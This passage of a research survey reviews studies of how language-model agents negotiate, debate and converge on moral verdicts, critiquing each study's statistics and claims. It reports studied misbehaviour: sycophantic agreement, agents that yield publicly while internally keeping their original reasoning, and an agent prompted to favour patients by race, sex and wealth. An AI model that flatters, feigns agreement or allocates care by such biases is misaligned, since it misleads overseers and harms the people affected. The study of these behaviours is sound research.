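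A vote could replace the designer's judgment at any of these stages, but someone would still have to decide who votes, what to ask them and how to count the answers. Baum and Slavkovik argue that these are moral decisions too, and that a learned model can hide them. Sometimes it is right not to combine views at all. If someone considers nudity wrong and wants her own phone to block it, letting a poll of other users decide would violate her autonomy. This point comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who proposed that some matters should be up to the individual, but also showed that a rule can't always guarantee this along with other desirable properties.

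Even modest requirements can conflict. Baum and Slavkovik list some that they consider minimal for value aggregation. One is that adding another good feature must raise an option's score. Averaging, which AJAR can use to combine its judges' scores, fails this requirement. For example, an option that scores 0.9 on one value drops to 0.7 when the average includes a second good feature that scores 0.5. Baum and Slavkovik also require that a single value be left unchanged. No rule can meet both requirements on a scale with a top score, such as the 0 to 1 scale they mention, because an option whose only feature has the top score cannot improve when another is added.

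Baum and Slavkovik overstate their disagreement with Conitzer and colleagues, who also ask whose judgments should count, what people should judge and which rule to use, and who don't present the answers as morally neutral. Conitzer and colleagues note that a rule needn't give everyone equal weight, for example if some evaluators have more experience. Baum and Slavkovik are right that a vote can't settle the moral questions involved in setting it up, but the same is true of other methods. In argumentation, for example, the smart home's decision depended on a value order and a lifting rule that somebody had to choose. Designers can use social choice theory to see which desirable properties each voting rule lacks, though the theory can't determine which rule is morally right.

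### Language models divide hospital care

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether negotiation can produce fairer decisions than either party would make alone. Two language-model agents had to divide a limited supply of intensive-care beds, ventilators, two kinds of medication, nursing hours and operations among eight hospital patients. Each agent proposed and justified an allocation over three rounds, then submitted a final one. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two open-weight models from 2024.

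Agent A received passages from a philosophical text representing one of six ethical frameworks, such as Mill for utilitarianism or Rawls for the view that the worst-off come first. Its opponent was either agent B, which had no ethical instructions, or agent C, which was instructed to favour patients who were white, young, male, rich or citizens. The combinations of 50 groups of patients, six frameworks and two opponents produced 600 debates.

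Most of the measures use the share of a patient's needs that an allocation meets. If a patient needs four kinds of resource and receives some of three, the share is 0.75. The utilitarian measure multiplies each patient's share by their chance of survival and adds up the results. The Rawlsian measure is the lowest share among the patients. Two others give extra weight to disadvantaged or vulnerable patients, a fifth measures how much the shares vary, and the last measures inequality in nursing hours.

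The table gives the average of the Rawlsian measure for each agent's final allocation. Chaki and colleagues report no results for the sixth framework, libertarianism.

| Agent A's framework | A, facing B | B | A, facing C | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.504 | 0.418 | 0.462 | 0.233 |
| Egalitarian | 0.673 | 0.573 | 0.615 | 0.283 |
| Rawlsian | 0.668 | 0.371 | 0.593 | 0.061 |
| Prioritarian (extra weight for the worse-off) | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.711 | 0.503 |
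| Care ethics | 0.703 | 0.525 | 0.615 | 0.185 |

Agent A consistently did more for the worst-off patient than its opponent, but it did less when it faced the biased agent. Chaki and colleagues attribute this drop to agent A compromising with agent C to correct it.

The frameworks didn't always have the intended effect. The prioritarian agent scored higher than the Rawlsian agent on the Rawlsian measure, and higher than the utilitarian agent on the utilitarian measure (5.541 to 5.170). Chaki and colleagues suspect that the models have a built-in prioritarian bias. The measures may also contribute, because any amount of a resource counts as meeting the need, so an agent can improve on several measures at once by giving many patients a little of everything. The utilitarian scores are also puzzling because, according to the paper, survival chances were random numbers between 0 and 1, which would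 limit the average score to about 4 even if every patient's needs were met.

Chaki and colleagues' published averages don't establish their main claim, that the agents' joint allocation can meet standards of fairness that neither agent's first proposal met. They report averages for each agent's final allocation, but none for the first round or for a joint allocation. Their significance tests compare the two agents with each other, so they don't show that debating improved either agent's allocation.

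The paper compares first-round and final scores for only one debate, and that debate made the results worse. The lowest share of needs met in agent A's allocation fell from 0.50 to 0.25. Both final allocations also exceeded the hospital's 45 units of one medication, using 50 and 53. Chaki and colleagues present this debate as a negative example. In another debate, agent C at first gave nothing to four patients it was biased against, and later offered some of them a little medication and nursing but no surgery. This supports the paper's more cautious conclusion that an agent with ethical instructions can moderate a biased one without converting it.

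In their discussion, Chaki and colleagues say that deliberation "sidesteps" Arrow's impossibility through compromise. In the abstract, they say more cautiously that it "navigates rather than resolves" the constraint. Arrow's theorem is about rules that combine a given set of rankings. Changing the rankings through negotiation gives the rule a different set to combine, but neither refutes the theorem nor gets around it. If the agents end up with the same ranking, any rule that respects unanimity will adopt it. If they still disagree, they need a rule, and the theorem applies to it as before. One could also treat the whole debate as a rule that turns the agents' initial rankings into a final one, but that rule would have to violate one of Arrow's conditions, perhaps by producing no result for some combinations of rankings.

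Chaki and colleagues also say Arrow's theorem explains why the agents failed to agree on a fair outcome. But the theorem doesn't imply that two parties can't agree, and none of its conditions requires fairness to patients. A dictator who cared equally about every patient could allocate the beds fairly. The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings alone, so it doesn't cover the utilitarian measure, which adds up the patients' expected benefits.

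The agents had no rule for reaching a decision when they still disagreed. For one patient, agent A proposed 10 units of medication, 10 hours of nursing and an operation, while agent C offered 5 units, 5 hours and no operation. Averaging the two would give agent C's deliberately racist proposal as much weight as agent A's, and would yield half an operation, which is impossible. Majority voting would produce a tie. The hospital would have to decide whether agent C's preferences should count at all, and no rule for combining preferences can settle that question.

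## How language models influence each other's moral verdicts

The hospital agents' positions in Chaki and colleagues' experiment sometimes moved closer together, but the published scores don't show why. A language-model agent may change its verdict on a case because another agent gave it a good reason, because the others outnumber it, because it spoke second, or simply because it was asked again.

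Multi-agent debate, in which language models discuss a question with each other, began as a way to improve factual accuracy and reasoning. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) traces it to a 2023 proposal by Yilun Du and co-authors. Moral cases usually have no agreed answer to check the result against, so researchers study which models change their verdicts and under what conditions.

### How a discussion runs

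A program runs the discussion and passes messages between the agents. It usually follows five steps:

1. Each agent receives a system prompt, a text that comes before the conversation and sets out the task, the possible verdicts, the format of replies and the rules for ending.
2. Each agent reads the case and gives a first verdict with an explanation.
3. The program copies each agent's message into the input of the others.
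4. Each agent answers again and either keeps or changes its verdict.
5. The program stops when the verdicts match or when the agents reach a maximum number of rounds.

A model has access to earlier rounds only because the program includes them in its input, so its own earlier verdict is another message in the transcript.

In a simultaneous protocol, all agents answer at once and see each other's messages only in the next round. In a sequential protocol, they take turns, so the second speaker has read the first speaker's message before giving any verdict. Both are much looser than the formal dialogue protocols described earlier, because an agent can ignore an objection or contradict itself without retracting anything.

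### Blame in a thousand everyday disputes

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) compares the two protocols using posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. From 3,272 posts written between January and March 2025, the researchers kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. The agents could blame the author, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

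The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The system prompt told them that finding the correct verdict was the top priority. They could change their verdict, but not just for the sake of consensus. Each debate lasted at most four rounds. In the simultaneous protocol, the pairs behaved as follows:

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed their first verdict |
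|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

Some of these figures must be wrong. The middle row adds up to 103%. The last row would mean that Gemini changed its verdict without reaching agreement in at least 12% of dilemmas, but the paper's list of common outcomes implies that it kept its first verdict in most debates that ended without agreement. The contrast between GPT and the other two models is too large for these errors to explain.

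GPT had a lot of influence because it almost never changed its verdict. It blamed only the other party in 79% to 85% of its first verdicts, compared with 51% to 56% for Claude and Gemini, and the final verdicts in its debates mostly resembled its own. A model can influence verdicts this way however good its arguments are.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also asked each model separately for its verdicts, without mentioning a debate. GPT's verdicts differed from its first verdicts in the debates in 13% to 15% of dilemmas. Once a debate had started, however, it changed its verdict in only 9% of the dilemmas on which it disagreed with Claude, and in about 1% of those on which it disagreed with Gemini. GPT therefore probably kept its verdicts in debate partly because its earlier ones were in the transcript, so its consistency there doesn't show that it had a settled view.

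The debate setting itself strongly affected Gemini's verdicts. When judging alone, Gemini blamed only the other party in about 27% of dilemmas. In the first round of a debate, before it had seen its opponent's response, it did so in about 51%. Its solo and first-round verdicts differed in about 46% of dilemmas, which is more often than it changed its verdict during any of the debates. Some of this is random variation, but most of the shift towards blaming the other party must come from the prompt.

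### Who speaks first

The sequential protocol reversed GPT's behaviour. Nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round when Claude spoke first and GPT second, compared with only about 40% when GPT spoke first. The two had agreed 66% of the time when they answered independently, so GPT moved towards Claude's verdict, while Claude seems to have moved away from GPT's. Gemini conformed to both other models, and about 90% of debates in which it spoke second ended in the first round.

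With three agents, nearly every debate reached consensus, but the speaking order affected which verdict the agents reached. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, more than 70% of dilemmas ended with the agents blaming the other party. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. A designer might choose the speaking order for convenience, without realising that it partly determines who gets blamed.

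### Inertia and conformity in one equation

Sachdeva and van Nuenen separate two tendencies. Inertia is the tendency to keep one's earlier verdict, and conformity is the tendency to adopt verdicts that others have given. They estimate both with a statistical model that gives each possible verdict v a score:

score(v) = θ + φ + α · own(v) + γ₁ · earlier(v) + γ₂ · same(v)

- θ is the model's general preference for verdict v. GPT has a high value for blaming the other party, for example.
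- φ is the pull of the particular dilemma towards v, whichever model is judging it.
- α is inertia. It counts only if the model itself gave verdict v in the previous round, in which case own(v) is 1. Otherwise own(v) is 0.
- γ₁ is conformity to previous rounds, and earlier(v) is the number of times v appeared in them.
- γ₂ is conformity within the current round, and same(v) is the number of agents that have already given v in it. This term drops out of the simultaneous protocol.

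The probability of verdict v is e^score(v) divided by the sum of e^score over all five verdicts. Adding a coefficient to a verdict's score therefore multiplies its odds against any other verdict by e^coefficient.

If a hypothetical model has a γ₂ of 0.7 and no initial preference between blaming the author and blaming the other party, one earlier speaker who blames the author raises the odds of that verdict from 1:1 to 2:1 (50% to 67%), because e^0.7 is about 2. Two such speakers raise the odds to 4:1 (80%). If the model also blamed the other party in the previous round and α is 1.1, the odds fall to 4:3 (57%), because e^1.1 is about 3. With five equally likely verdicts at the start instead of two, one earlier speaker would raise the probability of the verdict they chose from 20% to 33%.

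The next table gives the multipliers that Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated from the debates.

| Model | Its own previous verdict | Each matching verdict in earlier rounds | Each matching verdict earlier in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

These numbers explain how GPT can be hard to sway in one protocol and easy to sway in the other. In the simultaneous protocol, only its strong inertia and the weak influence of earlier rounds affect its verdict. In the sequential protocol, a single verdict from an earlier speaker has slightly more effect than GPT's own previous one, and in the first round GPT has no previous verdict to keep.

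Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested DeepSeek-V3.2 in a further set of debates. It had about as much inertia as GPT but reacted to earlier speakers in the opposite way. A verdict given earlier in the same round halved the odds that DeepSeek would give it too, so conformity is not a general feature of language models.

The sizes of the estimates depend on how the equation is set up. Letting inertia and conformity interact improves the fit and shrinks most of the original coefficients, but the differences between models largely remain. A more important limitation is that the equation counts verdicts but has no term for the content of an explanation, so it can't distinguish an agent that finds an argument convincing from one that copies the previous speaker.

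### What agreement does to the stated values

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also compared the models' explanations. They had a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or child welfare. They then scored the similarity of two explanations by dividing the number of values they shared by the total number of distinct values across both. For example, two sets of five values that share three score 3/7, or about 0.43.

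| Pair | First round, later agreed | Last round, later agreed | First round, never agreed | Last round, never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 0.345 | 0.453 | 0.286 | 0.304 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.268 | 0.431 | 0.269 | 0.305 |
| GPT and Gemini | 0.274 | 0.418 | 0.229 | 0.270 |

When pairs of models started out disagreeing and then agreed, the overlap in the values they cited grew by about 30% to 60%, but it grew much less when they never agreed. Claude and Gemini often took up GPT's emphasis on personal liberty after changing their verdicts, while GPT most often took up empathy and understanding.

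This doesn't show that the values changed before the verdicts, which would be good evidence of persuasion. Each message gives a verdict and then explains it, so a model that adopts another's verdict for any reason has to justify it, and may borrow the justification it has just read. The labels are also rough. The labelling model's overlap was 0.53 with a human judge and 0.64 with itself on a second attempt. Averages over thousands of messages can still show a trend, but not whether the values caused the change of verdict.

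### Changing the instructions

When the prompt made consensus as important as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often. GPT showed the largest increase but still changed its verdicts less often than the others. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's figures, failures to agree fell from 17.4% to 7.3% for GPT and Gemini and from 9.4% to 6.2% for Claude and GPT, and rose slightly for Claude and Gemini. The two decreases contradict their statement that consensus didn't become more common. When they told the models to focus on persuading their opponents, failures to agree rose for every pair.

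*Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) reports an even larger effect of instructions. Three agents representing different stakeholders debate for five rounds, then vote on a moderator's proposal drafted to address all their requests. A new system prompt made the models name the stakeholders, trace consequences two steps ahead and state their uncertainties before committing to an action. On one set of cases, this turned what Cooper and Velásquez call a "6% debate standoff" into full consensus 95% of the time. Because the consensus rate depends so much on the wording of the prompt, it is a poor measure of how persuasive the arguments were.

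Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once to limit costs, so individual dilemmas might turn out differently in another run. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all from early 2025, and chose them partly because they don't reason before they answer. They warn that newer models, which do, have overtaken these three. The revision rates therefore may not hold for the models people use in late 2026. Two of the 2026 studies discussed below also used models at least as old as these.

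### Debaters with assigned personalities

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, tested whether an assigned persona changes how a model judges and argues, using 131 relationship disputes originally from the same Reddit forum on which human judges were evenly split. They created 500 personas that varied in age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B played these personas and rated who was to blame on a scale from 1 (the post's author) to 5 (the others).

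Ideology and personality affected the first ratings most. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least and authoritarian-right personas most, while social class made no significant difference. All the models except Qwen leaned towards blaming the author, with or without a persona. GPT-4.1 leaned the other way in the experiment with 1,000 posts, so this tendency seems to depend on the model, the cases or the form of the question.

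Pairs of personas that disagreed then took turns for up to five rounds, and each gave a new rating after its turn. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones, as did personas high in openness, agreeableness or conscientiousness. Liu and colleagues treat agreement as a form of persuasive success, but a persona can also reach agreement by giving in.

They therefore also measured self-alignment, the share of agreements in which a persona's final answer matched its first one. Personas low in openness, agreeableness or extraversion scored higher, so the open and agreeable ones may have agreed more often partly because they gave up their first answers.

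Self-alignment shows which agents changed their verdicts, but not why they did. A model told to play an agreeable person may agree whatever the argument is, because the instruction in effect tells it to. Liu and colleagues point out that many of the patterns match findings about human psychology. The models could have learned to reproduce these patterns from text about people, without weighing the arguments as people do. Over time, the agents in the debates did appeal less to emotion and authority and become more confident in their answers.

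### A jury that hardly ever moved

In Sidney Lumet's 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, one juror in a murder trial persuades the other eleven to acquit. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreates the jury with twelve language-model agents. Each agent had a persona based on one of the film's jurors, including his biases and key arguments, and could read the whole case file. The agents voted every twelve turns, and the deliberation ended when they were unanimous, when three votes in a row brought no change, or after 150 turns.

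Ersoz tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout under three conditions, with three runs of each. In the first, the personas included the film's starting votes, eleven for guilty and one for not guilty. The second left out these votes. The third kept them and added an instruction to weigh all the evidence and accept sound counterarguments.

| Condition | GPT-4o, average vote changes per run | Llama 4 Scout, average vote changes per run |
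|---|---|---|
| Starting votes | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No starting votes | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Starting votes and open-minded instruction | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Seventeen of the eighteen runs ended without a unanimous verdict. In the other, a Llama jury without starting votes acquitted the defendant after 64 turns. Ersoz concludes that the agents recited evidence and acknowledged objections but rarely updated their views.

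The results are also evidence against simple conformity. If agents always followed the majority, the lone dissenter would have joined the other eleven and the jury would have convicted. Instead, both sides mostly kept their assigned positions. The personas may explain this better than a general inability to deliberate, since an agent playing a stubborn, prejudiced juror follows its instructions by refusing to listen.

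Eighteen runs can support only tentative conclusions, and Ersoz calls the study exploratory. Ersoz suggests that GPT-4o was rigid because it had more intensive training on human feedback. But the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate this cause. The film is also a questionable standard because its plot requires the minority to win, which isn't true of real juries. Both models had also probably encountered the story during training.

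### Agents that ask questions

The agents in these experiments mostly make statements. Borah, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *CURIOUSTOGETHER*, studied agents that have to ask each other questions. Three copies of the same model answered alone, discussed the case for two rounds, then answered individually again. The experiments compared groups where all, one or none of the agents were "curious", meaning only that their prompt told them to ask questions. The six models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

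Two of the eight tasks are relevant to moral judgment. In the first, agents with male and female names divided up work, and Borah and colleagues counted how often the agents gave all the stereotypically male tasks to men and all the stereotypically female ones to women. This happened in about 25% of scenarios with curious agents and 40% of scenarios without them. One curious agent asked why it had been assigned to registration when it had technical expertise.

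For two of the models, Borah and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came from discussion or merely from combining several answers:

| Method | Llama-3-8B, stereotyped assignments | Qwen-2.5-14B, stereotyped assignments |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.5% | 65.8% |
| One agent that criticises and revises its own answer | 40.3% | 36.0% |
| Several agents without discussion | 49.6% | 32.4% |
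| Several agents with discussion | 33.1% | 27.2% |

Discussion did best for both models, but for Qwen, most of the improvement over a single agent appeared even when the agents exchanged no messages. The remaining gap of about 5 percentage points is small for a test with 111 scenarios.

The second task used ETHICS, a collection of scenarios that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. In one, a thief thinks he deserves community service instead of jail because he is white. Asking questions made no significant difference to accuracy on this task. The paper's text gives an accuracy of 48.97% with curious agents and 49.39% without, but one of its tables shows the same 0.42-point gap in favour of curiosity. Both accuracies are about what random guessing would achieve, so the result is little evidence of whether questions improve moral judgment.

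In a stricter comparison, both groups received the same instructions about fairness and open-mindedness, but only one had to ask questions. On 60 ETHICS scenarios, asking questions raised accuracy from 20% to 30% for Mistral-7B but lowered it from 63.3% to 60% for DeepSeek-7B. Borah and colleagues also noticed that the agents hardly ever disagreed by the end of these discussions. They interpret this as sycophancy, the tendency to tell others what they want to hear.

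### Telling a reason from a show of hands

To find out whether a reason changed an agent's verdict, an experimenter has to vary the reason and keep everything else the same. Suppose an agent judging the smart-home case wants to call the police, and another agent replies that the house should tell only the parents because the smoking was medical. The experimenter could alter this message in several ways:

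| Change to the experiment | If the reason persuades the agent | If the agent defers to the verdict or its source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the reason and keep the verdict | It changes its verdict less often | It changes just as often |
| Replace the reason with an irrelevant one | It changes its verdict less often | It changes just as often |
| Keep the reason and remove the verdict | It still changes its verdict | It keeps its verdict |
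| Have the agents speak in a different order | The order makes little difference | The last or first speaker has more influence |

If the agent switched in 60% of trials with the full message and in 50% with the verdict alone, the reason would account for only about 10 percentage points. The verdict and the reason can both influence the agent at once, so the experimenter needs rates over many trials, not one example.

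The experiment with 1,000 posts varied the order, and the strong order effects suggest that reasons were not the only cause of GPT's and Gemini's changes. The models may still have responded to reasons, since an explanation may be more convincing to an agent that hasn't yet committed to a verdict. The persona debates and the jury simulation don't vary the reasons either. *CuriousTogether* compares discussion with no discussion, which shows whether messages matter but not which part of them matters. In all four designs, agents exchange positions together with the arguments for them.

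Researchers have studied this influence in more depth on factual questions. *Minority Sentinel* cites a finding by Choi and colleagues that debate was no more accurate than independent answers when the answers were combined in the same way. Much of debate's apparent benefit came from voting. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) separates each incoming message into its stated answer and its reasoning. It also makes the agent answer immediately after reading the messages, before writing any reasoning of its own. This helps distinguish the effect of another agent's reasons from the effect of arguments the agent comes up with itself.

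Applying these methods to moral cases raises a further difficulty. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) distinguishes between agents that conform to fit in and agents that treat the others' answers as information. On factual questions, treating answers as information can be sensible, because an agent with less information has good reason to rely on one with more. It makes less sense when all the agents are copies of one model, as in *CuriousTogether*. Their agreement is weak evidence, just as the ventilation system added nothing when it repeated the air sensor's report. A verdict-only control would also help explain group-wide shifts, such as the utilitarian boost that *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports.

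An agent might also give in publicly while its internal processing stays the same. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined this in four models with questions that require an intermediate step, such as identifying which country a city is in before naming its currency. Agents that gave in to the majority still represented the original intermediate step internally, even when the researchers hid or removed the agents' earlier answers. This suggests that they changed what they said more than what they had worked out. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a person who has truly changed her mind can also remember her original premise. Moral verdicts may not contain a comparable step that researchers could look for.

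*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses a design better suited to moral cases. A model rates on a seven-point scale whether a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three should get a hospital bed first. The prompt includes an answer the model supposedly gave earlier, then presents an argument and asks for a final choice. An experimenter can vary the supposed answer to measure inertia separately from any real preference. In the group version, three other agents argue with the model from positions assigned by the prompts, so an experimenter can also vary how many agents take each side.

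A reason applies to more than one case, so another test is whether the agent applies it to new ones. If the agent decided not to call the police because of the point about medical use, it should reach the same verdict in another house where the smoke comes from medical use, and return to its first verdict in a house where the sensors show recreational use. An agent that had merely copied the verdict would have no basis for treating the two houses differently.

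## What groups of language models conclude

Even a full explanation of why agents change their verdicts would not show whether discussion pushes verdicts in a particular direction, or whether the group's conclusion is better than what its members would have said alone.

### A shift towards accepting harm

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Anita Keshmirian, Razan Baltaji and colleagues report that after a group discussion, agents are more willing to accept harm to a few for the benefit of many. They call this shift the utilitarian boost.

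The study tested GPT-4.1 and five open-weight models. In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote a private argument and rated how acceptable the decision was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds. Their instructions were to work towards a consensus and to adjust their opinion if the arguments warranted it. Each copy then gave a final rating in a private reflection.

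Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.36 (a pooled estimate of 0.31 on the log-odds scale). The effect was larger in personal dilemmas, in which someone harms a person directly, for example by pushing one man to his death to save five. In these dilemmas, discussion multiplied the odds by an estimated 1.81 (0.59 on the log-odds scale). If solo agents rated such acts 5 or higher 20% of the time, groups would do so about 31% of the time. Discussion made no significant difference in impersonal dilemmas, where the harm is indirect, as when someone flips a switch.

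| Model | Effect of discussion (log-odds) | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 (significant only in groups of three) | 1.8 |

When judging personal dilemmas alone, GPT-4.1 was the strictest model, with an average rating of 2.66, and QwQ was the most lenient, with 3.56. Both averages are below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so part of the boost may be weaker disapproval rather than approval.

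The paper prints one discussion in full, about a wartime dilemma. An enemy doctor plans to perform fatal experiments on one of a parent's two children and lets the parent choose which. If the parent refuses, the doctor will take both. The first agent rated choosing a child at 2 and the second at 3. Neither ever lowered its rating. By the end of the discussion both had reached 6, and in private one of them went up to 7.

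Some of the agents' reasons were relevant, such as the parent acting under coercion. But they had made that point by the end of the first round, and mostly repeated it in later turns. The second agent introduced "moral resilience", the idea that making the choice preserves some humanity in a horrific situation. It later raised its score from 5 to 6, partly because the earlier scores might underestimate the complexity of the case, which is no reason to think the choice more acceptable. Coercion also usually excuses a person without making the act right, and a single scale of acceptability can't separate excusing the parent from judging the act right.

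Two features of the design make it hard to attribute the boost to the exchange of arguments. Solo agents answered once, while group agents considered the case seven times, and only the groups were told to seek consensus. Keshmirian and colleagues didn't test a solo agent that reconsidered the case for six rounds, or a group without the consensus instruction. That instruction could explain why the agents converged, but not why their ratings rose. Since the ratings started low, a general pull towards the middle of the scale could explain part of the rise, but not all of it, because the agents' ratings in the wartime case went well past the middle.

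The boost also depended on the questions. It was much stronger in a set of dilemmas based on historical events, with an estimate of 2.12. In another set, which compared harmful actions with harmful omissions, discussion instead made GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 less accepting of harmful omissions, and Qwen 2.5 less accepting of harmful actions. The paper's conclusion that models "uniformly" show the boost is therefore too strong.

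### Outcomes, norms or inaction

Human groups show a utilitarian boost too, and psychologists have proposed several causes, including lower stress and stronger social ties. But in an experiment that Keshmirian and colleagues cite, groups that discussed how to divide limited resources shifted towards helping the worst-off rather than towards the greatest total benefit.

An agent may accept harm to a few because it cares more about outcomes, because it cares less about moral rules, or because it is more willing to act. Dilemmas about killing one person to save five can't separate these causes, since the killing has the best outcome, breaks a rule and requires an action. The CNI model, developed by the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues, separates them by using four versions of a dilemma. It treats each response as the result of up to three steps:

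- With probability C, the agent does whatever has the best consequences.
- Otherwise, with probability N, it follows the norm.
- If it does neither, it stays inactive with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

In the classic version, the probability of acting is C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). The next table starts from invented values (C = 0.3, N = 0.5, I = 0.6) and changes one value at a time.

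| Version | Chance of acting at the start | If C rises to 0.5 | If N falls to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting has the best outcome and follows the norm | 79% | 85% | 71% |
| Acting has the best outcome but breaks the norm (classic) | 44% | 60% | 50% |
| Inaction has the best outcome and follows the norm | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| Inaction has the best outcome but breaks the norm | 49% | 35% | 41% |

An agent becomes more willing to act in the classic version if it cares more about outcomes or less about norms. In the third row, caring more about outcomes makes it act less often, while caring less about norms still makes it act more often.

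Marta Rokosz and colleagues applied the CNI model to human groups in 2025 and, according to Keshmirian and colleagues, found that the boost came only from greater sensitivity to consequences. The abstract of *Many LLMs* contrasts this with groups of language models, which supposedly become less sensitive to norms or more impartial.

The results support this contrast only in part. With all six models pooled, discussion significantly raised ratings only in the version where acting has the best outcome and follows the norm (p = 0.045). Keshmirian and colleagues themselves attribute this to greater sensitivity to consequences, the same cause as in humans. That interpretation is also doubtful, because greater sensitivity to consequences should raise ratings at least as much in the classic version. In the table above, it adds 16 percentage points there and only 6 in the first row. The paper compares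 ratings for each version but does not estimate C, N and I, which would have tested the explanation more directly.

The contrast with humans is based on results from individual models. GPT-4.1's ratings rose only in the classic version. This suggests that its groups make exceptions to rules when the benefit is large, but the result barely reached significance (p = 0.049). Llama 3.3's groups shifted in several versions and, according to the paper, became more favourable even to decisions with the worst outcomes.

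A second measure, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, separates impartial concern for everyone from willingness to harm someone as a means. According to the paper's text, discussion increased impartiality. But in the table of group effects, the estimates for five of the six models are negative for impartiality and positive for instrumental harm, which would mean that groups became less impartial and more willing to harm someone as a means. If the table's signs are reversed, the groups became less willing to cause harm, which fits poorly with the boost in personal dilemmas. The evidence for a boost in these models, mostly from 2025, is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence for any particular cause.

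### From 6% to 95% agreement

The copies in that experiment had no opposing interests. Cooper and Velásquez gave three agents different roles in a conflict: the person who formally decides, the person most affected and a third party. Their main set of cases includes a whistleblower at a drug company and an engineer working on self-driving cars. They ran five cases with two models, ten times each, and compared four procedures.

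| Procedure | Full consensus | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The agents debate and choose from a fixed list of actions | 6% | Most debates ended in a standoff |
| The agents may propose new actions, and a moderator looks for a synthesis | 9% | The moderator found a synthesis in 82% of debates, but the agents didn't settle on it themselves |
| The agents accept the synthesis, accept it with changes, or reject it | 0% | Nobody rejected it, but every agent wanted a different change |
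| The moderator merges the changes into one proposal, which the agents must accept or reject | 95% (78 of 82) | The agents cast 242 of 246 votes in favour |

The 6% and the 95% come from different procedures, so the improvement can't be due only to the system prompt that made the agents name stakeholders and uncertainties. The percentages also have different denominators. The 95% excludes 18 of the 100 debates, which never reached the final vote because the moderator produced no synthesis. If those debates count as failures, the consensus rate is 78%.

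A second test ran 30 everyday dilemmas with each of two models, for a total of 60 debates. The agents agreed before the final vote in 22 debates, and 35 of the other 38 ended in consensus. They therefore reached agreement in 57 of the 60 debates, although Cooper and Velásquez report "combined convergence" of 100% and no rejected proposals. Replacing the moderator with a model from another company made little difference overall. With GPT-5.4 nano playing the stakeholders, 44 of 50 votes ended in consensus under the new moderator, compared with 36 of 40 under the original.

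Cooper and Velásquez take the final votes as evidence that agents revise their positions when somebody addresses their objections. But the proposal changed at least as much as the agents did. On average it addressed 2.98 of the three agents' requests, and an agent may vote for a proposal that contains what it asked for without having changed its mind. The procedure also no longer let agents accept the proposal with further changes, the answer that had prevented consensus in the previous design.

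The outcome could still be valuable, and Hitchcock and colleagues' protocol has a stage for revising proposals this way. But the outcome is closer to a compromise than to a consensus in Habermas's sense, because each agent can accept the proposal for the sake of its own part.

Merging requests works best when they are compatible. In the smart home, the parents might want to hear about the smoke first and the manufacturer might want a log, and the house could do both. If one party wants the house to call the police tonight and another wants it never to call them, the moderator has to choose a side or find wording vague enough for both to accept. Cooper and Velásquez didn't measure how specific or workable the proposals were, so a high consensus rate could reflect good solutions, vague ones, or agents that vote for whatever the moderator proposes.

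The four rejections are some evidence against the last possibility. They came from agents in the roles of the affected and third parties, in the whistleblower and self-driving-car cases, where granting one party's request directly harmed another's interests. A better test would give the agents proposals that are presented as addressing their objections but don't, or that leave out one agent's request. If an agent accepted these just as often, its vote would be weak evidence of whether it agreed.

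### A judge with adjustable ethics

The moderator in these debates influences the result without stating any moral standard. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes the Council of Hierarchical Agentic Language (CHAL), a system that makes the standard an explicit setting. CHAL is designed for defeasible questions, where a better argument could in principle overturn any position.

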